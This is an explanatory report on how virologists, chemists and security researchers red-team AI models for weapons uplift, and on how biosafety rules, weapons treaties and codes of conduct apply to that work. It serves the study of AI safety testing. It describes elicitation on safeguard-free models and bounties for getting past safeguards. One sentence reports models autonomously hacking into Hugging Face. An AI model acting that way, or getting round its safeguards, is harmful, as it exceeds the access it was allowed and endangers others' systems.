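# Professional norms of virologists, chemists and security researchers who test AI models for weapons knowledge

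## What are these experts asked to do, and why does it trouble some of them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text, including scientific papers and computer code. Some of what they learn could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into a computer network. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon therefore try to find out how much help a model would give, usually before they release it. A software engineer may not be able to tell a workable laboratory protocol from a plausible but wrong one, so developers hire virologists and chemists to judge the model's answers, and security researchers to judge those about computer attacks. Some of these specialists work directly for the developer, often for a few days in total. Others belong to evaluation firms, university groups or government bodies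 such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In this work, *red teaming* means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, with the owner's permission or in the public interest. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a harmless example in which people testing GPT-4o's voice mode found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice when it answered.

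*Elicitation* means trying to get a model to show the most it knows or can do on a subject. A model that fails a geometry problem at first may solve it once the tester rewords the question, supplies a calculator and allows more time for reasoning. The later result is a better guide to what a determined user could get from the model.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than with other available resources. For a harmless example, suppose one group of beginners writes soufflé recipes with a search engine, another group uses a model, and pastry cooks mark the results. The difference in marks is the uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, with public tools alone as the baseline.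 Not all developers use that baseline, so two reports of uplift may compare a model with quite different things. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), for example, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker.

Knowledge is *dual-use* when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, as a locksmith's manual does. Much knowledge in biology and chemistry is dual-use. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, observed in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. An *information hazard* is a risk created by spreading true information. For example, the master code for a hotel's room safes becomes a hazard if someone posts it in the lobby.

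### The forms of the work

In open-ended probing, the developer gives the expert access to the model, a description of it and some areas of concern, and otherwise leaves the expert to explore. The expert produces a log. Ahmad and colleagues list its usual contents as each prompt with the model's output, or the whole conversation, plus a category, a risk rating and notes on how the tester arrived at the rating. The developer's staff compare the log with company policy and may reuse it. For its image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and built automated tests from the enlarged collection. Developers can therefore keep using a tester's prompts long after the tester has left. Outsiders usually see only a few selected examples in the system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

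Other experts write examination questions. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, designed a set of virology problems about troubleshooting laboratory work. Scientists answered questions within their own speciality to provide a human score for comparison. Because each question has an answer key, a developer can use it to test one model after another without calling the expert back. The evaluator and the developer work with the questions, and the public sees only the score. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that Claude models had gone within a year from scoring below the experts on this test to scoring comfortably above them.

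Judging answers is a separate job that doesn't require talking to the model. Amazon's (2025) technical report on its Nova models describes a team at the consultancy Deloitte that assessed the model's replies to 30 biology questions for scientific accuracy and for usefulness to someone seeking to do harm, then probed further wherever a reply looked worrying. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, specialists scored each step of an attack plan for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success, without knowing whether the plan's writer had used a model. Judges give their scores and comments to the organisers, who publish averages.

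Uplift studies need people to write plans as well as specialists to judge them. Gupta and colleagues recruited non-specialists as the writers. Biology participants had to have passed at least one relevant college course but could not hold a degree in the field. One group planned with only a search engine, and another had the model from the start. A crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, so the researchers could separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. The specialists sometimes rated the model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, but the researchers could confirm material uplift only in the radiological domain.

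For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no weapons background 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The groups were small, and a good written protocol doesn't ensure that the experiment would work. Still, each participant hands over a complete written plan, which is probably the most sensitive document that testing generates. Graders and the developer read these plans, but the system card shows a chart instead.

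Bounty programmes reward outsiders for getting past a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025), accepted testers signed a non-disclosure agreement that covered every prompt, answer and finding.

### The testing of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. It had engaged more than 50 by the model's launch in March 2023, according to the system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It approached people with research or industry experience in chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, but also in law, education, healthcare and economics, so weapons were only part of the exercise. OpenAI acknowledged that this way of choosing experts favoured highly educated people and those with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

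For the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. The exercise ran for six months, and each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on it. Most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour, or roughly $1,000 to $4,000 each. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* describes one tester, the chemical engineer Andrew White, as someone OpenAI paid "to try and make it do something bad".

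OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 could provide information that would help someone develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough to produce a weapon, since materials and laboratory equipment remain hard to get. It thought the main danger was the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and present it in a way a non-expert could follow. That conclusion goes a little beyond the test, because the testers were specialists who already knew what to ask, and their time savings are weak evidence about novices.

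Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, examined how someone might use GPT-4 in a cyberattack on military systems. She told Murgia that she had not expected such detailed instructions. Over the months of testing, she and other security testers saw the model's responses become considerably safer.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since formalised the work and moved much of it to standing organisations. Amazon divided the Nova tests by field, giving biology to Deloitte, chemistry to the Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University, and radiological and nuclear risks to the firm Nemesys Insights. OpenAI gave SecureBio two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. SecureBio found that the model beat all the expert human scores on its question sets, though the results on longer, multi-step tasks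 were less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI offered suggestions on elicitation while SecureBio kept control of its methods.

Governments also take part. An Anthropic system card from early 2026 lists a round of red teaming with CAISI. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 that included tests by the UK AI Security Institute on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

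The Mythos Preview card describes in detail how a developer now turns expert opinion into a decision. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it could significantly help with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. More than a dozen biology experts, including virologists and immunologists, and two experts in chemical weapons defence worked with a "helpful-only" version of the model, with its safeguards removed. They rated uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could offer) and scored the feasibility of the resulting plan separately.

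Anthropic treats a median uplift grade of 2 as a meaningful signal of the lower level. For the higher level, it looks for a grade of 4 from a third of the experts, with a minimum of three. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. If about five experts had graded differently, the result could have changed.

Small panels have drawn criticism. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, had reached the lower level but not the higher one. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objects that the human tests behind this judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic asked no third party to check it. If the decision depends so heavily on so few people, it matters how willing they are to push the model and how frankly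 they record its answers.

### Where the work and the norms collide

Testers succeed when they get a model to produce an answer that nobody should create or circulate under the norms of their own profession, and they then have a written record of it. A biologist who would never publish a dangerous method may have to coax it out of a model, decide whether it would work, and file it with an explanation of the rating. That explanation can be as sensitive as the answer. Mythos Preview's testers found the model overconfident and prone to needlessly complicated designs, and an expert who notes exactly where such a plan fails has also partly explained how to fix it.

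The simulated red-teaming exercises in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) left the researchers with harmful text that a reader could act on. The paper prints only enough of it to show that the technical detail was there. It also warns that people who review the output of automated red teaming face much the same exposure as those who probe models by hand. Ahmad and colleagues count information hazards among the risks of red teaming, along with psychological harm to people who must think like adversaries. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

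The stakes have risen since 2022. GPT-4 mostly gave its testers a faster way to find public information. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and expert testers often use models without safeguards.

These concerns probably trouble virologists more than testers in other fields, because a virus copies itself, though this comparison is inferred more from the hazards than from testers' own statements. In its 2025 essay, Anthropic gave this as a reason for putting biology first: an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its initial target, unlike weapons with more local effects. Virologists also can't fully resolve their doubts by experiment. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that nobody can test the whole chain, because that would mean having someone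 actually build a bioweapon. Virologists therefore have to judge dangerous text by reading it, and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman fears that "one screw-up" in their field could destroy public trust.

Chemical agents do not multiply as viruses do, and the difficulty for chemists is more that an international treaty bans chemical weapons outright. A chemist who uses a model to suggest a new nerve agent, as White did with GPT-4, has done on a computer the first part of work that the profession forbids in a laboratory, although the chemist has made nothing.

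Security researchers come from a culture that respects finding flaws. They can test a model's attack in a digital environment, whereas biologists would need what Jasper Götting of SecureBio calls "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Vendors can often fix the flaw, which makes a written record of the attack much less dangerous. Until they do, a working attack endangers anyone who runs the vulnerable software. Models can also carry out attacks autonomously, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

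## What do dual-use rules ask of a virologist, and do they cover a conversation with a model?

Virologists had rules about handling dangerous microbes decades before they had any about dangerous knowledge. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued its first guidelines on recombinant DNA nearly 50 years ago, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). Those guidelines deal with *biosafety*, which means preventing accidental release or exposure. *Biosecurity*, which means preventing theft and deliberate misuse, became a concern for ordinary university biologists mainly after 2001. Early that year, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. That autumn, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators.

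*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the committee behind it for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it evade detection, or help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

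The committee left most decisions to scientists. It wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to review such experiments and journal editors to decide about publication. It also wanted a new national board to advise the government, and officials set one up in 2004, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

The board then proposed defining *dual-use research of concern* as, roughly, life-science research with a legitimate purpose whose results could be directly misused to cause serious harm. Under the version the government adopted in 2012, scientists must be able to reasonably anticipate the misuse from what they know at the time, the misuse must be direct, and the threat must be significant, with broad potential consequences. Without the word "directly", the category would include a large part of biology. The results include knowledge as well as products, as they do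 in the definition in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026), so a written method can be of concern even if the lab has no dangerous samples.

### The dispute over the bird flu papers

The best-known dispute over this idea began in late 2011. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

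The US government asked the advisory board to read both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department passed the recommendation to the authors and editors, who were free to refuse it. The editors of *Science* took it seriously but wanted the government to guarantee that responsible scientists could still get the missing details. Officials never set up a working system for that.

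Opinion then moved towards publication. In February 2012 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board read revised versions and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, and granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods. Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

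Scientists still disagree about whether anyone should have done the work. Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious disease institute, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature, and that the need to stay ahead of one could justify an experiment that looked risky. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), a hostile rereading of that argument, the virologist Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had weighed the risks and benefits before the controversy began. He adds that the experiments could never have predicted the next pandemic, which came from a coronavirus.

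The board's first recommendation is the closest precedent for testing a model, because it separated a finding from the instructions for reproducing it. The board thought journals could publish the finding that a bird flu virus can become transmissible between mammals, but not the instructions for making one. A tester's log contains many instructions of this kind, or a model's attempts at them. But the precedent is weak, because the board changed its mind within four months and the instructions were published.

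### The American rules from 2012 to 2026

The first federal policy is dated 29 March 2012, when the board was meeting to reconsider the flu papers. It required agencies to search the research they funded for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven listed effects. A 2014 policy required research institutions to do much the same and to set up review bodies for it. In 2017 the government added guidance on how to review research before funding it, if the work was likely to involve pathogens that scientists had made more capable of causing a pandemic.

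In 2024 the U.S. government merged these rules into one policy. NIH told its grantees that the policy had two categories, dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) said the policy would take effect on 6 May 2025.

On 5 May 2025, one day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it and stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". *Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger properties, only some of which make it more dangerous. NIH (2025) announced in June that it would terminate some projects, and it suspended others. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026) reports that NIH-funded researchers and NIH's own policy office struggled to apply the order's criteria consistently, because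 a reviewer has to know the particular microbe well enough to predict what a change will do to it.

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research in two parts, and a project must meet both. The research must be "with a biological agent" and must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

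- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- conferring resistance to treatment or preventive measures, or helping the agent evade detection
- increasing its stability or its ability to spread
- changing the hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. These outcomes closely follow the 2012 list. Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of them were already in the Fink report.

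Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition. They may fund *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the outcomes, but only after outside reviewers conclude that it doesn't meet the full definition. "Potential" means that experts see a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome. They needn't be confident that it will happen, but a remote technical possibility isn't enough.

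A virologist who applies for a federal grant must first decide whether the project falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, she and her institution's review committee, which has at least five members who know the life sciences, first analyze the risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, she and the committee then prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. These go to a single national review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said their work was not covered.

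Once a project is funded, the local committee checks it at least once a year. If the work unexpectedly begins to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the virologist must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such a change may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier policies relied heavily on lists of pathogens, whereas the new one focuses on consequences. Judging consequences takes longer than checking a list, and two competent scientists may reach different answers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports stricter controls, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that agencies could end up anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi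 Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria.

Much of the new system has yet to start. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to create the national review body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to institutions. Another passage in the policy gives agencies 180 days for guidance about their own programmes, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day figure. Universities have until 16 January 2027 (180 days) to establish their committees. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist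 and mentioned no guidance from any agency, though it may have missed some. It did record that work NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous remained on hold.

### A virologist at her kitchen table

Suppose a virologist at an American university, with an NIH grant, spends a few evenings at home questioning a model for an AI company, which pays her by the hour and keeps the log. Whether the 2026 policy covers this work depends on who funds it, whether it is life-science research, whether it involves a biological agent, and whether any committee has to review it.

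Federal money doesn't pay for this evening work, so the funding ban and the national review don't apply to it. But her employer does receive federal money, and the U.S. Government policy requires such institutions to evaluate all life-science research conducted there and to report any potential dangerous gain-of-function work that other funders support. Private contract work that she does at home is hard to describe as research at the university, though that description would fit better if she used her office, her students or a university account. If a federal agency commissioned the test instead, whether the policy applied would depend on its other definitions.

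The policy doesn't mention chatbots or red teaming, so a university lawyer could argue either way about whether a virologist who tests a model is doing life-science research. The policy's definition covers anything "pertaining to the study or use of living organisms, viruses, or their products", by any of biology's methods, including bioinformatics, though one could say that she is studying software. An uplift study in which biologists write a virology protocol with a model's help probably comes closer to the definition than an evening of miscellaneous questions.

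The policy on dangerous gain-of-function research may not cover a virologist's conversation with a model, because such research must involve a biological agent and the virologist has none. The policy deals separately with *in silico research*, which is done by computation alone. It does not prohibit this research, even when the purpose is to "design novel forms of biological agents", but it does apply if a scientist then proposes to create or modify a dangerous agent based on the results. The drafters may have had specialised design software in mind, but a conversation with a chatbot also fits the description of in silico research, if it is life-science research at all.

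The policy makes an exception for computational work that involves an "entity of concern", including research in a country the government considers a threat. This could matter to someone who tests models for a foreign developer. The policy doesn't name the countries, but it gave officials 120 days to list them.

A model's answer might describe a kind of modification that the government refuses to fund. The description alone doesn't bring the virologist under the policy, because she isn't proposing to make the modification. If she tested the idea in her university laboratory, the rules would apply to the experiment no matter where the idea came from.

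Under the policy, an information hazard may count among the "negative societal consequences", and scientists have to consider "informational" risks when they assess a proposal. But these provisions apply only when there is research with an agent to assess, so a virologist could get a hazardous protocol from a model without anyone having to assess the risk.

So no committee under this policy reviews the conversation. Her university's committee handles potential gain-of-function research, and the national body handles such research when an agency is considering funding it. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but approving individual tests is not part of the group's task. The AI company may review the work itself.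 If it receives no federal funding, the policy only "strongly encourages" it to copy the official procedures, and only for research in the covered categories.

One duty does extend to the virologist's work outside the university. Key personnel on federal projects must disclose non-federal support for their professional research, including support in kind. If her evening work testing models counts as research and development, she may have to tell her university and NIH that the company supports her, but she wouldn't have to tell them what she asked the model.

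### The same virologist in the laboratory

By contrast, before she creates a genetically modified virus in her day job at a university with NIH funding, she normally has to register the experiment with an institutional biosafety committee, which examines procedures and containment. Many experiments cannot begin until the committee approves them. Its members come from several specialities and include people from outside the institution. NIH (2026) listed ten members present at the January 2026 meeting of the committee for its own Bethesda campus, including clinicians, a virologist, an expert on animal research, biosafety officers and a member with no affiliation to the institution.

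Since June 2025, institutions have had to post the minutes of these meetings online, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. They must also report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days. They must immediately report a spill that clearly exposes someone in a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four containment levels, and any possible exposure at levels 3 and 4. These guidelines don't require a similar report when a tester emails a dangerous answer to the wrong colleague.

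In August 2026, NIH proposed widening biosafety review, but the draft policy still applies only to research "in laboratory settings". The current guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material. The draft would add toxins, prions and unmodified microbes that cause human disease (NIH, 2026). It would also cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. Public comment closed on 19 October, and NIH had not issued a final version by late November. A separate measure, announced by NIH on 13 November, will require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. That rule could stop a dangerous plan when someone places an order, but it doesn't apply to writing the plan.

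There are good reasons to regulate laboratories more strictly than conversations. A conversation can't infect a technician or release a pathogen, and a committee that had to approve every computational question about a pathogen would delay a lot of harmless research. But the case for leaving computation unregulated weakens as computers replace experiments. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) describes specialised models, trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, that can increasingly predict which hosts a virus will infect and what its mutations will do. Researchers once needed animal experiments to find this out, and a committee would have reviewed them. The paper therefore favours reviewing risks and benefits at an earlier stage. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey also proposed in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research should reflect the risks from AI,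 according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Recent stories*. These arguments are strongest for the specialised models. A chatbot's advice about a virus may be wrong, and testers are there partly to check whether it is.

### The weapons treaty and the codes of conduct

Outside the United States, the broadest rule is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. Under Article I, member states agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no preventive, protective or other peaceful justification. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. The convention binds governments, which have to pass their own criminal laws to bind individuals.

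Article I concerns agents and weapons, and a model's answer is neither. Testing a model to prevent misuse also seems to be a protective purpose, though governments have long argued about how far defensive research may go in exploring threats. Even so, it is difficult to read the article as a ban on asking questions.

Codes of conduct cover more than the treaty does, but they have less force. The *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), which Chinese and American scholars wrote with an international network of science academies, set out ten principles for institutions to adapt. These include guarding against the misuse of data and expertise, as well as of biological products and equipment, and weighing the biosecurity risks of disseminating findings. A virologist who explains to a company why a model's protocol would fail is supplying expertise, so the principle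 on misuse applies to her fairly naturally. It gives her reason to ask who will read the explanation and how the company will store it, though it doesn't require her to refuse.

WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) takes a similar approach, treating biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research as parts of one problem and giving responsibilities to funders, publishers and institutions as well as scientists. Both documents are voluntary. NIH's announcement of the 2026 policy, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeals to the same ethic, "the shared responsibility of every scientist" to consider the benefits and risks of every experiment. A conscientious virologist could apply this responsibility to a conversation with a model, but she would be doing so on her own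 initiative.

### How many life scientists know or follow these norms?

The evidence on researchers' awareness of dual-use risks is old and rather thin. Starting in 2004, the British researchers Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert held seminars on dual-use research that eventually reached more than 2,000 participants in over a dozen countries. They found that few participants had thought of their own work as a possible contribution to weapons, and that many knew little about the Biological Weapons Convention. The seminars were discussions with whoever attended, so they have no response rate and give no reliable percentage for the profession.

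The US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science approached 10,000 of the association's members in the life sciences for *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2009), and nearly 2,000 replied. About 260 people, or around 15 per cent of those who answered the relevant question, said they had changed their behaviour because of dual-use concerns. Some had avoided a project or a collaboration, and others had limited what they communicated about their work.

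Four in five people did not reply, so the true share could be quite different. Scientists who already cared about biosecurity were probably more likely to respond, in which case 15 per cent is too high. The sample also covered life scientists of every kind, and virologists who work with dangerous pathogens deal with these rules far more often than, say, plant ecologists do. But the survey does show that some scientists abandoned work or withheld details before the first federal policy in 2012, so at least a few virologists might be just as cautious with a model even if no rule required it.

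## What do the weapons ban and chemists' codes ask of a chemist?

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that governments destroy their stockpiles, and it sends inspectors to chemical plants to check that they match what governments have declared. The Biological Weapons Convention, the corresponding treaty for virologists, has no inspectors.

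In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to help or encourage anyone else to break the ban. In the text reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, members must also destroy their production facilities and any chemical weapons they abandoned in another member's territory, and they may not use riot control agents as a method of warfare. The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas in war, and many governments joined it while reserving the right to reply in kind, an exception the convention does not allow.

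Members must also encourage the peaceful uses of chemistry, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, the Indian authority that administers the treaty.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Many chemicals that can kill people have ordinary uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water. Phosgene killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A list of forbidden substances would have crippled the chemical industry and missed every poison invented afterwards.

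The Chemical Weapons Convention builds its definition of a chemical weapon around purpose. In the treaty text on OPCW's website, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the purpose. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. A laboratory that calibrates detectors may hold a few milligrams of a nerve agent, but it would struggle to justify a drum of it. The definition also includes munitions and devices designed to release toxic chemicals, so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon.

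The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity. They also include protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, because designing gas masks, antidotes and alarms requires studying nerve agents. Testing an AI model to prevent misuse could count as protective, as it could under the biological treaty, though the negotiators finished the text in 1992 and did not have such testing in mind.

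The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A member state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

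A chemical can be illegal as a weapon even if the schedules don't list it. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the schedules didn't list that family of chemicals. Member states added the family the following year, but the general purpose criterion already covered the agent because the attackers meant to kill someone with it.

### Possessing, designing and asking

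A chemist may work at a waterworks that stores enough chlorine to kill many people, and armies have used chlorine as a weapon. She and her employer break no rule, because they use it to disinfect water and keep a reasonable amount for that purpose. If she hid one cylinder in her garage and planned to open it in a railway station, that chlorine would become a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is not on any of the ban's schedules.

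A chemist runs drug-design software at home, and it generates a molecule that it predicts to be extremely poisonous. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its chemical action on life processes. A drawing on a screen has no chemical action, so she doesn't possess a toxic chemical. But Article I forbids developing weapons as well as having them, and development can begin with a design. If she designed the molecule for the weapons programme of a government that had joined the treaty, that government would be violating it before anyone made the chemical. If she designed it to find out whether existing equipment could detect it, she would be doing protective work, even though the file could be identical.

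She then asks a chatbot about the molecule. The answer is text that may be wrong, and she is now a step further from any real substance. The treaty doesn't forbid asking questions, but her question could still be part of something forbidden, for example if she passed the answer to someone she knew was planning an attack. This is an inference from the treaty's general wording, which doesn't mention software or AI.

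Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to a chemist only through national criminal law. OPCW can't inspect her conversation with an AI model. Its expert group on AI acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

These rules are fairly favourable to a chemist who tests models in good faith. The American policy on dangerous virus research mostly doesn't cover computational work until someone proposes an experiment. The chemical weapons treaty doesn't separate computation from experiments in this way, but her purpose counts in her favour. That purpose is hard to prove, because a stranger who reads her log can't tell what she intended unless she or the developer wrote it down.

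### Two codes without penalties

The Hague Ethical Guidelines date from 2015. OPCW's AI group noted that members of OPCW's advisory board on education played a key role in writing them. The guidelines' central principle is that chemists should use their achievements to benefit humankind and protect the environment. Chemists should also protect chemicals, equipment and facilities from theft, make sure nobody uses them for destructive purposes, and report misuse, including misuse of scientific knowledge, to the authorities. Chemists who supervise others take on some responsibility for what those people do.

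The Global Chemists' Code of Ethics followed in 2016, under the leadership of the American Chemical Society. It applies similar principles to research, publication, safety, security and the environment, including that chemists should guard against the misuse of their science.

Neither document binds anyone by itself. Universities, companies and professional societies can use the Hague guidelines to write their own codes. A society may discipline a member who breaks its code, but many chemists belong to no society, and an AI company can hire them anyway. The OPCW's group cited research suggesting that codes work best when scientists, policymakers and security specialists keep talking and working together. A joint workshop of the OPCW and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry reached a similar view in 2005, when it urged teachers and journal editors to include the treaty in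 courses and professional guidance.

Both codes predate chatbots that can discuss chemistry competently, so applying them to a test of an AI model takes some interpretation. They give a chemist no clear grounds to refuse, but good reason to ask who will read her explanations of a model's mistakes, much as the Tianjin guidelines do for a virologist.

### The taboo and its critics

Chemists may also feel a reluctance that has little to do with any document. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price asked why governments regard gas with a horror they don't feel toward shells and bullets, which have killed far more people. He found two common explanations insufficient: that gas is uniquely cruel, and that it doesn't work well in battle. Other weapons also cause terrible suffering, and armies have sometimes found gas effective.

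Price looked at how the ban developed. In 1899, delegates at a peace conference in The Hague outlawed projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, although no army had yet used such weapons on a large scale. This put gas in a category of its own, so when armies released it in the First World War, their critics could call it a violation. People also associated gas with poison, which they had long despised as a treacherous weapon, and governments came to treat avoiding gas as a mark of civilised nations. The restraint of the European armies in the Second World War then strengthened the habit of not using it. On Price's account, the taboo is a product of this history, and gas could have become an ordinary weapon if events had gone differently.

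The obvious objection is that people keep using chemical weapons. Iraq used them against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s. On 21 August 2013, the Syrian government used them on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus, killing more than 1,400 civilians according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), though other estimates are lower. Syria joined the convention that autumn and declared an arsenal, but in May 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, OPCW staff found a large quantity of chemical weapons that Syria had never declared.

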